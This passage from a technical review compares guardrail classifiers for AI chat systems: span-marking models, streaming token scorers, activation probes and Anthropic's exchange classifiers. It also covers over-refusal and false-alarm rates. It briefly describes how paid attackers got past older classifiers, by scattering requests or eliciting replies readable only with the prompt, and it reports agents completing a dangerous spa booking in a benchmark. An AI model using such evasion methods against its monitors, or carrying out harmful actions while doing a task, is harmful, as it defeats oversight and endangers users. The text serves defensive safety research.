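| Llama 3.2-3B, labels only | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, no harmless spans | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, all spans | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
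| Mistral-7B, labels only | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B, no harmless spans | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B, all spans | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

Classifiers detect harm about as well with labels alone as with labels and marked spans. The spans seem to help with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Because every prompt in that set is harmless, Gemma's rise from 0.68 to 0.82 means that its false alarms fell from 32 to 18 per hundred prompts. Llama improved by 15 points and Mistral by 4.

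Most of this gain comes from marking the harmless spans. Marking only the harmful phrases changed accuracy on the look-alikes by +5 points for Llama, +3 for Mistral and −4 for Gemma. Marking the harmless ones as well added a further 10, 1 and 18 points, respectively. That fits the idea that a model needs examples of "kill" marked as harmless before it stops treating the word as harmful.

The gain could also come from the number of classes. The label-only models learned two, benign and malicious, while REMEDy's main task adds a third, "doubtful". A model with a class for prompts that only look dangerous may flag fewer of them even if nobody marks any spans. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label worked without spans. Training on three classes without spans would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra class and how much from the spans, but Piano and colleagues don't report that experiment.

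The choice of test set also favours the REMEDy models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 80,000 look-alike prompts. A language model wrote harmful requests and then rewrote each one into five harmless versions. For example, it turned "how to kill a person" into a request to describe making a realistic prop knife for a play. Three other models voted on whether each result was safe. The hard set is about 1,000 of these prompts, chosen because several leading models refused them.

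REMEDy contains 760 safe prompts from OR-Bench. Piano and colleagues kept the test prompts out of training, but a training prompt and a test prompt could still be rewrites of the same harmful request in the same model's style. XSTest, a hand-written benchmark for over-refusal, would have been a good independent check, but all 250 of its safe prompts are also in REMEDy.

Some of the look-alikes may also be harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were toxic before the vote, 1.8% of those that passed would be toxic. The share is probably higher in the hard set, since a prompt that several models refuse is more likely than most to be harmful.

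The WildGuard test set, published with the guardrail model of that name, shares no source with REMEDy. All three label-only models beat their fully trained versions on it by two points. This counts against the broader hope that spans help a model generalise to unfamiliar prompts, but it doesn't refute the finding on look-alikes, because the test mostly measures something else.

The models' scores before any retraining complicate the result further. On the look-alikes, Llama 3.2-3B started at 0.81, so training on labels lowered its score and training on spans raised it again. Mistral started at 0.75 and ended at 0.70 even with all the spans. Gemma started at 0.15, and labels alone account for most of its improvement. Its final score is also uncertain. Piano and colleagues' main results give 0.75 for the fully trained Gemma on this benchmark, not 0.82, which would cut the benefit of the spans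 from 14 points to 7.

The results were similar for ordinary verdicts in later work on HateXplain. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained one part of BERT's attention to match the human highlights. The match improved, with F1 for overlapping spans rising from 0.019 to about 0.54, but macro F1 for the verdict stayed near 0.68 however much weight they gave to the highlights. The bias score that had improved for Mathew and colleagues stayed between 0.71 and 0.72, below the 0.762 of the original BERT without highlights.

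*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) added a component to RoBERTa that predicts the highlighted tokens. Macro F1 rose from 0.724 to 0.732. The paper also reports 0.691 for a plain RoBERTa on the same task, and the 0.033 difference between that score and 0.724 is much larger than the 0.008 gain from the highlights.

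An improvement of about one point could come from a lucky random start, since the label-only runs on PLEAD differed by nearly two points. Highlighting the offensive words therefore seems to do little for the average verdict. Marking the innocent words is more promising, but the evidence so far comes mainly from REMEDy and a test set related to its training data.

### Comparison with guardrail models

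Even if marking spans did not improve accuracy, an operator might still choose a span model that was as good as the alternatives, because it would also show where the unsafe text is. The next table compares REMEDy's models with existing guardrail models. "Disguised" refers to the WildGuard prompts written to hide their intent. The scores are F1, except for accuracy on the look-alikes.

| Model | ToxicChat | Aegis | Look-alikes | WildGuard test | Disguised |
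|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, all spans | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| GLiNER-large | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| NuNER-Zero | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| LlamaDuoGuard-1B | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| WildGuard-7B | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.29 | – | – |

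Gemma is competitive on every benchmark. The small span models do well on ToxicChat and Aegis, but REMEDy includes training prompts from both. On the WildGuard test, they beat ShieldGemma and lose to Llama Guard 3 and LlamaDuoGuard. On the look-alikes, where span training is supposed to help most, they beat only WildGuard.

Piano and colleagues then tested three of the retrained language models on CoSafe, a set of 1,400 conversations in which the last message looks harmless until the reader connects it to earlier ones. In an invented example, a user discusses a poison and then asks, "How much of it would someone need?" REMEDy contains only single prompts, but retraining on it raised accuracy by 30 points for Llama 3.1-8B, 17 for Mistral and 10 for Gemma.

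These gains are large, but the comparison is with models that had no safety retraining. The test did not include a label-only version, so the labels alone could explain the gains. CoSafe's conversations also cover harmful topics, so a model could score higher simply by rejecting more of them.

An operator also has to accept REMEDy's categories. Piano and colleagues found that the retrained models kept using the 21 labels even when the instructions supplied different ones. A company with a different policy would need to mark new spans and retrain the model, while a developer using gpt-oss-safeguard can rewrite the policy text.

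### How people rated the spans

Seven annotators rated the spans that the retrained Gemma produced for 100 malicious prompts. They judged whether the spans together justified the label, whether any were wrong or irrelevant, and whether the spans made sense without the full prompt.

| Question | Scale | Mean | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the spans justify the label? | 1–3, higher is better | 2.89 | 85.7% |
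| Are any spans wrong or irrelevant? | 0–2, lower is better | 0.28 | 69.6% |
| Are they clear on their own? | 1–3, higher is better | 2.94 | 90.8% |

The raters clearly found most of the spans sensible, but the agreement figures are less informative than they appear. A mean of 2.89 out of 3 requires at least 89% of the ratings to be 3s, and two people assigning scores at random in those proportions would agree 80% to 90% of the time. The mean of 0.28 for wrong spans implies that between 14% and 28% of the ratings reported a problem.

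Piano and colleagues call the first measure "faithfulness", but that term usually refers to whether the spans produced the model's decision, which this measure doesn't test. A rater can see that "create a deadly poison" justifies the label without knowing whether the model relied on those words. The sample also contained only malicious prompts, so nobody rated the spans for harmless messages that the model wrongly flagged, which are the important case for a customer disputing a flag.

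## The case for scoring every token and acting on one verdict

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues point out in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) that when a product shows a response as the model writes it, a guardrail model that needs the finished text either delays the response or gives its verdict too late.

A streaming classifier avoids both problems by judging a response as it is generated. It scores every token, but the system uses the scores only to decide whether to let the response continue. If the bank's assistant began to read out the landlord's balance, the classifier could stop it before the amount appeared. The system would need only a stopping point, rather than the start and end of the offending words that redaction would require.

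### Reusing a whole-text classifier

An operator could instead run an ordinary guardrail model repeatedly on the growing text. Qwen Team simulated this by resubmitting the whole response so far after every 32 tokens. A 512-token response then needs 16 checks, which read 4,352 tokens in total, or 8.5 times the length of the response. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, reads each token once, and its running time grows roughly in proportion to the response's length.

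Accuracy is a bigger problem than cost. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained several models on complete responses and then ran them on unfinished ones. They also trained three of the same base models to learn from unfinished text, as versions of their own Streaming Content Monitor (SCM). The table shows the share of harmless responses each classifier wrongly flagged.

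| Base model | Complete text | Unfinished text | Unfinished text, SCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 3.1% | 9.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.2% | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 6.7% | 36.8% | 2.3% |

Some of the extra false alarms may come from a stricter effective threshold, since the 7-billion-parameter model also caught more harmful responses on unfinished text (98% instead of 92%). But the smallest Qwen model flagged four times as many harmless responses and caught fewer harmful ones.

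A model trained only on complete responses has not been trained to score unfinished ones. It can also raise a false alarm at each new token, so the risk of one grows with length, as it does under the "any span" rule. Training on unfinished text addresses the first problem, but it requires a label for every unfinished text, and researchers have chosen very different labels.

### Three meanings of a token score

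**This token contributes to the harm.** SCM computes

c(t) = P(harmful | prompt, tokens before t, token t)

Every system in this section computes a probability from the prompt and the text so far, so what the number means depends on the training labels. Li and colleagues first tried to label harmful words by comparing the probabilities that an uncensored model and a safety-trained version of it gave to each word. They also tried asking a strong language model to identify the words. When they checked the results by hand, neither method gave reasonable labels.

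The FineHarm dataset, which contains about 29,000 prompts with responses, uses a cruder method. A language model labels each sentence, and every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence then counts as harmful. About a third of the words in the dataset's harmful responses are labeled harmful.

During training, SCM also has a second scorer that judges the whole response. A penalty enforces the rule that a harmful response must contain at least one harmful token. If h is the score for the whole response and m is the highest token score, the degree to which the model obeys the rule is

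1 − h + h × m

and the penalty is the negative logarithm of this number. With h at 0.9 and m at 0.2, the result is 0.28, which gives a large penalty. Raising m to 0.95 brings the result to about 0.96, and the penalty almost disappears. Removing this penalty lowered macro F1 from 97.9 to 92.5 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version and from 97.5 to 96.1 for the largest. It also blurs what the score means, because Li and colleagues use it to bring knowledge of the whole response, including the part still to come, into the score at each token.

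SCM stops a response once it has flagged k tokens. As k increases from 1 to 10, precision rises from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall falls from about 0.99 to 0.91.

**The text so far is already unsafe.** This is what Qwen3Guard-Stream estimates. To make the labels, Qwen Team cut each unsafe response at every token and had several models write continuations. A cut passes the first test if at least 85% of the completed responses are unsafe or controversial. Many models will write something harmful after even an innocent opening, however, so a second model also judges the text up to the cut, without guessing what comes next. If b is the first token at which both tests indicate harm, then

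label(t) = 1 if t ≥ b, and 0 otherwise

Every token from b onwards therefore gets the unsafe label, regardless of its content. To avoid stopping on a momentary error, the system acts only when two tokens in a row are classified as unsafe or controversial.

**The finished text is likely to be unsafe.** StreamGuard, the classifier that Kavumba and colleagues built, predicts

V(t) = average harm of (prompt, tokens 1 to t, continuation), over likely continuations

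The average over all likely continuations is impossible to compute exactly, so Kavumba and colleagues estimate it from a sample. They generate four continuations from each of four language models and use Qwen3Guard to score all 16. If Qwen3Guard rated 12 clearly unsafe and the rest clearly safe, the target would be 0.75. They give the example "To build a bomb, first you must". This text contains no instruction yet, so a detector of text that is already unsafe may let it pass, while StreamGuard should give it a high score.

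Suppose the bank's assistant replies, "Your landlord's balance is $8,140 and your card works." The invented scores below show what an ideal classifier of each kind might return for this sentence.

| Meaning | Your | landlord's | balance | is | $8,140 | and | your | card | works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes to harm | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
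| Already unsafe | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Will be unsafe | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the contribution scores pick out the spans "landlord's balance" and "$8,140", which an operator could mask. The "already unsafe" scores stay high to the end because later text can't undo the disclosure of someone's balance. Highlighting every high-scoring token would therefore wrongly mark "your card works" as unsafe. Highlighting by the forecast scores would make the same mistake and also start earlier, before the assistant has disclosed anything.

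So only a contribution score resembles a span, and even SCM's labels mark contribution imperfectly. FineHarm's method would label both "card" and "works" as harmful because they are a noun and a verb in a harmful sentence. An operator who wants to show token scores to human reviewers needs to know which kind of score the classifier produces.

### Learning token scores from whole-text labels

All of these labels take work to produce. Anthropic's researchers have tried to do without them by training on one label for the whole text. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, gave every token in a response the label of the complete response. If y is that label and p(t) the classifier's prediction after t tokens, they minimise

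λ × (next-token loss) + the sum over t of BCE(y, p(t))

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the model assigns more probability to the wrong answer. The next-token loss, weighted by λ, maintains the classifier's ability to model ordinary language.

Kavumba and colleagues object that this method labels harmless openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever they begin an unsafe response. Enough data reduces this problem because the same words also begin harmless responses. The prediction that minimises the penalty for an opening is the share of responses starting with it that turn out to be harmful. But that share comes from the training data, where harmful text is far more common than on a real service.

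Sharma and colleagues also had to account for stops being final. If a classifier's score rises high enough at token 50 to stop the response, a lower score at token 60 can't undo the stop. During training, they therefore gradually replaced the score at each token with the highest score so far. Using the highest score from the start of training could have made it unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would have affected the model's updates.

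The first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version, limited to chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. It also increased computing costs by 23.7%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the cost by reusing work that the protected model has already done. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

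z(t) = w · a(t) + b

Here a(t) contains the activations at token t from all layers, and w and b are learned. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns the raw score z into a probability. The probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for a protected model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

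The training labels cover whole exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues consider two exchanges that begin with the same harmless text, only one of which becomes harmful. Because one is labelled harmful and the other harmless, ordinary training pushes the score towards 0.5 throughout the shared opening. The opening itself is harmless, so the researchers wanted a low score there and made two changes to the training.

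**Sliding-window averaging.** The probe's score at each token becomes the average of the last 16 raw scores:

z̄(t) = (z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)) / 16

Averaging the scores of the last sixteen tokens prevents a single odd token from ending a harmless response. If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores +8, the +8 alone corresponds to a harm probability above 99.9%, but the average is −3.25, which corresponds to about 4%. Averaging also delays detection. If the raw score jumps from −4 to +4 when the harm begins, the average takes nine tokens to rise above zero. In deployment, the system uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it has to store only one number between tokens.

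**A weighted loss.** Each position's penalty gets a weight that depends on its own averaged score:

loss = the sum over t of w(t) × BCE(y, sigmoid(z̄(t)))

w(t) = e^(z̄(t)/τ) / the sum of e^(z̄(s)/τ) over all positions s

The temperature τ, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1, controls how strongly the weight favours high scores. Suppose a harmful exchange has 200 harmless tokens with an averaged score of −4, followed by 50 harmful ones at +3. With equal weights, the harmless tokens would account for 80% of the total weight, and the probe would learn to raise their scores. With τ at 1, they account for about 0.4%, so the probe can score them as harmless with almost no penalty.

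In a harmless exchange, the same weights penalize false alarms. Any stretch with a high score receives most of the weight, and its penalty is large because the label is "harmless". This matches how the system is used, where one confident false alarm ends the response. Giving confident low scores as much weight as confident high ones would not work, because it would penalize the probe for correctly giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange.

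Cunningham and colleagues tested the probes on about 7,000 attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each change alone reduced the share of successful attacks, and the two together worked best.

The resulting score most nearly means "already unsafe", although nobody marked where the harm began. But the training doesn't force the score to rise at the first harmful word. A harmful exchange produces a low loss as long as the score is high somewhere, so a probe could learn to react late, which is acceptable for a verdict but makes the score a poor basis for a highlight.

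### The production system

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange. When its score crosses a threshold, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system decides on a weighted combination:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Combining the probe and the classifier works better than using either alone, partly because they make different mistakes. Their scores on attacks were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

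Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, in a trial alongside the normal service. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. Attackers hired to test it spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness.

They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own measurements of four designs show a smaller difference. They report compute use relative to the older pair of classifiers.

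| Design | Computing cost | Traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe's main contribution is therefore the lower cost. Two of the designs without a probe flagged less traffic.

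A rate of 0.05% means 500 flags per million requests, counting both correct and false ones. The earlier worked example, with a 1% false positive rate, produced 9,990 false flags alone. The comparison favours Anthropic's system because it looks only for help with a few kinds of weapon. A bank would need a classifier for privacy, fraud and threats, where harmless messages resemble harmful ones much more often.

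### How early the systems stop

Li and colleagues found that SCM needed only the first 18% of a response on average. It caught about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. Alibaba AAIG's *PGuard* (2026), which describes another classifier that reads the protected model's activations, reports earlier stops. Of the unsafe responses PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% in the first 10% of tokens and 92.3% in the first 20%.

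A user would often see some harmful words even if the response stopped early. FineHarm's harmful responses average about 415 words, so 18% is about 75 words, and the harmful words occur at a roughly even rate from start to finish.

The prompt also makes early detection easier than it sounds. Nearly 99% of FineHarm's harmful responses answer a harmful prompt, and SCM reads the prompt. After a harmful prompt, the main task is to tell a refusal from an answer, and the first few words often show which it is. The task is harder when a response changes direction. One of Li and colleagues' examples begins by explaining that poaching is illegal, then continues, "However, for those who are determined", and gives instructions. SCM seems to have learned that such turns matter, since conjunctions are common among the words it flags before the one that triggers the stop.

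A better test compares where the classifier stops a response with where people think the harm begins. Qwen Team asked annotators to mark the first unsafe sentence in each response because annotators agreed too rarely on the exact token. Qwen3Guard-Stream's first flag fell inside the marked sentence in about 86% of 813 responses. Responses that included the model's reasoning were harder for the classifier, which detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of them.

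Kavumba and colleagues used the same 813 responses and counted a flag as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence. They also measured false positives on harmless responses from XSTest. The last two rows show StreamGuard trained on the highest or lowest score among the 16 continuations instead of the average.

| Classifier, 8 billion parameters | On time | Late | Missed | False positives, XSTest |
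|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict mode | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, average | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, highest | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, lowest | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Forecasting appears to catch more harmful responses without causing more false alarms, though the two classifiers also differ in their base models and training data. The timing figures are weaker evidence. In 91% of the responses, the marked sentence is the first one, so the test contains few cases in which a harmless opening turns harmful. Every response in the test is also unsafe, so a classifier that flagged everything at the first token would always be on time. The false positives on XSTest rule out that strategy.

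The software around the classifier can also delay the stop. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, one attacker seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. The classifier had flagged the text, but an error in the surrounding system let users receive up to 128 more tokens. Scoring less often to save computation causes a shorter delay. PGuard, for example, can compute its score only once every ten tokens, which adds a wait of up to nine tokens.

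### False alarms without the rest of the text

If the bank's assistant had correctly refused with "Your landlord's balance is private", its reply would have begun with the same four words as the harmful one, and a forecasting classifier with a threshold of 0.6 would have cut it off at "landlord's". Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) write in *FreoStream* that a streaming classifier may, for example, block a response about preventing overdoses at the word "overdose".

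Wang and colleagues measured over-refusal on four sets of harmless but sensitive prompts. With GPT-4o writing the responses, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard wrongly blocked 17.1% when it read the full response and 28.4% in its streaming version. *PGuard*'s tests of the 8-billion-parameter versions point the other way:

| Test of Qwen3Guard | Parameters (billions) | Full response | Streaming |
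|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o responses | 0.6 | 17.1% | 28.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 responses | 0.6 | 15.7% | 19.4% |
| *PGuard*, over-refusal benchmarks | 8 | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| *PGuard*, ordinary harmless conversations | 8 | 2.2% | 1.0% |

Size may explain part of the disagreement, since a larger model can make better use of incomplete context, but strictness probably explains more. The small streaming version also let fewer jailbreaks through than its full-response counterpart, 17% against 30% when GPT-4o wrote the responses. The large streaming version had a lower average F1 on responses than the large full-response version, 0.830 against 0.866, and may flag less of everything. To isolate the effect of missing context, someone would have to set both versions to catch the same share of harmful responses and then compare their false alarms.

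In Qwen Team's own comparison, streaming lowered F1 by about two points overall, so the loss looks modest for a classifier trained on unfinished text. Li and colleagues found a much larger loss when a whole-text classifier was used on unfinished text without retraining.

But SCM's low false positive rate did not carry over to other data. When *PGuard* tested the 7-billion-parameter version, the model's F1 was still 0.973 on FineHarm but only 0.590 on XSTest responses. The model flagged 9.1% of harmless responses from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, compared with 1.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Labelling every noun and verb in a harmful sentence may teach a model to react to vocabulary, though the narrow range of the training data could have the same effect.

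Researchers in 2026 have mostly responded by adding a second check before the system stops a response. In FreoStream, when the streaming classifier flags a response, the system runs a verifier, which is the same small model with an added reasoning component. The verifier outlines how the response will probably continue, reasons about the whole, and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the response only if both the classifier and the verifier label it unsafe. With GPT-4o, this reduced over-refusal from 28.4% to 7.2%.

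When Wang and colleagues removed the verifier, over-refusal returned to 28.7%, so it accounts for almost all of the improvement. The verifier reduces safety only slightly, since attacks succeeded on average 12.5% of the time with it and 12.0% without it. But the response continues while the verifier writes up to 1,024 tokens of its own. Wang and colleagues measured total running time, which rose only slightly, but the important measure for a user at risk is how much harmful text appears between the alarm and the stop.

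PGuard is designed to make the first alarm more reliable. It is trained on labeled segments of text and learns from positions near the end of each segment, where most of the relevant words have already appeared. Two of its three versions also carry a memory of earlier tokens, which makes their scores steadier. With one kind of memory, scores for about 93% of flagged responses stayed above 0.5 for at least 50 tokens in a row, compared with 60% to 69% for the version that judges each position separately. On the same base models, the versions with memory also wrongly flagged fewer harmless responses on the over-refusal benchmarks, 4.2% to 4.5% instead of 6.4% to 7.1%, though this is still well above Qwen3Guard-Stream's 0.5%.

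PGuard's main advantage is its low overhead. It slows a 122-billion-parameter model's output by at most 2.3%, while running a second large model as a guard can raise the total cost to 2.7 times that of the protected model alone. Like Anthropic's probes and ShieldHead, an earlier system of the same kind, PGuard reads activations. Kavumba and colleagues point out that such a classifier works only with the model it was built for, and only where the operator has access to that model's internals. StreamGuard reads text, so a company can use it with a model available only through an online service.

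The savings also leave room for a second check. When PGuard passed its flagged responses to a slower reasoning guardrail, the share of harmless Alpaca responses that the system blocked fell from 0.215% to 0.056%, or from about 61 responses to 16. Alpaca's general instructions are easy, though. On WildChat, smaller versions of PGuard flagged 4.4% to 5.4% of harmless responses, so the second model would have to check at least twenty times the share it checked on Alpaca. The second model also can't catch harmful responses that the first check missed, because it receives only flagged ones.

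## Whether harm has a location in the text

A span detector can mark harm only when it is in particular words, such as an account number. But if a bank's assistant replies "It's $8,140", the harm depends on whose balance the customer asked about, which the reply doesn't mention. The table orders harms from most to least local, using invented examples.

| Where the harm lies | Example | What a highlight captures |
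|---|---|---|
| In a word or number | An account number posted on a public forum | All of it |
| In an act and its target | "read me my landlord's balance" | The phrase, although each word in it is harmless |
| In what the words imply | "Funny how the fridge empties whenever the interns are in" | The sentence, but not the accusation of theft |
| In the sum of harmless parts | An order for a walnut cake, and a guest list that notes a nut allergy | Both facts, but not the conflict between them |
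| In the other side of the conversation | "It's $8,140" | The amount, but not whose it is |

### Words, acts and targets

Even in the top row, finding the word does not establish that the text is harmful. *HateXScore* (2026), which proposes ways to measure the quality of written explanations of hate speech, includes a post that casually complains about people lying and contains a form of a racial slur. The post's correct label is "non-hateful", but a model labeled it hateful and cited the word's history. A span detector that marked the slur as hateful would have made the same mistake.

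An act and its target are often side by side in a text, so one span can cover both, but they can also be further apart. If a bank customer writes "My landlord banks here too. Could you read me his balance?", the request is in the second sentence and its target is in the first. A reviewer who saw only "read me his balance" might assume the customer meant a husband with a joint account. The detector therefore has to mark "My landlord" as well and link it to the request.

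### Insults without an offensive word

Hate speech researchers turned to written explanations partly because highlights work badly on implied insults. According to *Chain of Explanation* (2022), highlighting words can reliably explain a verdict when a post contains obviously discriminatory language, but implicit hate needs an explanation in sentences. *Latent Hatred* (2021) had already trained language models to write which group an implicitly hateful tweet targets and what it implies. For the fridge example, the ideal output would give "interns" as the target and "interns steal food" as the implication. Moderators could use this explanation to judge how serious a post is, and a website could show it to the writer before the post goes up.

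In *HARM*, Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) call highlighted spans a shallow form of explanation. They point out that highlighting "ginger" does little to show that the writer is using it as an insult to redheads. Seven of the ten explainable hate speech datasets they reviewed rely mainly on highlights.

To test whether more context improves an explanation, one study had four language models explain 30,899 posts, first from the text alone, then with a human label for offensiveness, and finally with human notes on the targeted group and the stereotype as well. Annotators then ranked the three explanations for 200 of the posts. The average ranks were 2.18, 1.99 and 1.82, in that order, where 1 is best and random ranking would give 2.

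The preference for context is weak. On offensive posts, the explanation with the stereotype beat the text-only one 60% of the time. All three explanations came out in the expected order on only 21% of those posts, compared with 17% by chance. Vecchi and colleagues compared written explanations only with each other, so the study doesn't show that people prefer any of them to a highlight. The models that wrote the best explanations received the stereotype from human annotators, whereas a deployed classifier would have to infer it.

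Written explanations can also contain errors that highlights can't. In another example in *HateXScore*, a model writes that a post expressing hatred of a racial group qualifies as hate speech, then concludes that it doesn't. The model also mentions "anti-immigration sentiment", although the post has nothing to do with immigration. A span given by its start and end positions may cover the wrong words, but it can't add a topic that isn't in the post.

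### Harmless parts with a harmful sum

Sometimes no single part of the text is suspicious. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that read email and fill in web forms for a user. In one task, a colleague asks for a spa session for a client called Mei. Neither the session page nor the client record contains a warning, but the page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and the record notes that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C.

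If I is the instruction and o₁ to oₙ are the pages that the agent sees, every task in the benchmark has to satisfy three conditions:

harm(I) = false

harm(oᵢ) = false for every page i

harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true

Zhou and colleagues checked the second condition by measuring how well a language model could tell each harmful booking from a harmless twin, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The model averaged 0.00 when it saw only the page about the person or only the page about the item, and scored between 0.88 and 0.92 when it saw all the pages. People flagged only 2 of 144 single pages from harmful tasks and 3 of 144 from harmless ones.

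A guardrail model that read one page at a time would therefore miss the problem whether it returned verdicts or spans. A span detector that read all the pages could mark "40 °C" and "above 38 °C". But it could also mark the same two places in the harmless version, where the only difference is that the first number is 32 °C. The booking is dangerous because 40 is more than 38, and neither span contains that comparison.

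Stating the conflict in one sentence gives it a location in the text, and this changed the agents' behaviour. When DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models had to combine the pages themselves, they completed the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. When the user's instruction included a sentence stating both facts, they completed it in 1.1% to 22.0% of runs. Claude and GPT models never exceeded 3.6% even without the sentence, though for some this was partly because they left harmless bookings unfinished. These results are for agents carrying out tasks, not for classifiers, and the agents often flagged the danger when Zhou and colleagues asked them directly about the same pages.

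People can also deliberately split a harmful goal across a conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, found that the better monitors separated such conversations from harmless ones well, with an AUC of 0.95 (the chance that a harmful conversation scores higher than a harmless one). But all the monitors they tested were poor at locating the harm.

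### Replies that depend on the prompt

A classifier that reads only the reply "It's $8,140" must give the same verdict whether that amount is the customer's account balance or their landlord's.

Attackers exploited this weakness in Anthropic's older system, in which one classifier read the prompt and another read the response without it. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that scattered a request through harmless material and others that produced responses that could be understood only alongside the prompt. Such attacks also make the main model less capable. On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another.

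Anthropic then replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one classifier for the whole exchange. Paid attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk failure of the system if it obtained more than five answers, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk failures | Failures per million queries |
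|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |

The failure rate fell by about half, but the counts are small. If both systems were equally strong and the failures were independent, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the fifteen failures about 25% of the time.

The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 respectively. Cunningham and colleagues believe this matters little, because earlier tests showed that a system's strength depends mainly on its classifier. Classifier size is a more serious problem for the comparison. The older output classifier was a small model, while the exchange classifier used the larger Claude Haiku 3.5 to read responses. The larger model might have caught more attacks even without the prompt. Running it on responses alone would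 have separated the effect of its size from the effect of seeing the prompt, but they don't report that test.

A later two-stage system, which also judged whole exchanges, had five high-risk failures in 569,000 queries, again 8.8 per million. It used newer classifiers, and the attackers worked on partly different questions, so this result adds only modest support.

Examples like the bank balance are a stronger reason than these counts to show the classifier both sides of the conversation. A span detector can also read the prompt, as Piano and colleagues' models did in their multi-turn test, so the examples aren't an argument against spans as such. But a reviewer who sees "$8,140" highlighted in the reply still has to read the customer's question to find out what is wrong.

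### False alarms in long documents

Length causes problems even when the harm is in one place. If one flagged segment condemns a document, false alarms build up with length, as they do under the "any span" rule. For a classifier that judges 500 segments separately, wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones and makes independent errors, the share of harmless documents condemned is

1 − (1 − f)^500

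When f is 0.1%, this comes to 39%. To flag only 1% of harmless documents, the classifier could raise at most about one false alarm per 50,000 segments.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured the effect on six guardrail models. They placed short texts from safety benchmarks inside Wikipedia passages, cut the result into chunks and applied the same "any flag" rule. The table shows the average share of harmless texts that the models flagged.

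| Length in words | 64-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 21.8% | 14.2% |
| 1,024 | 30.8% | 16.6% |
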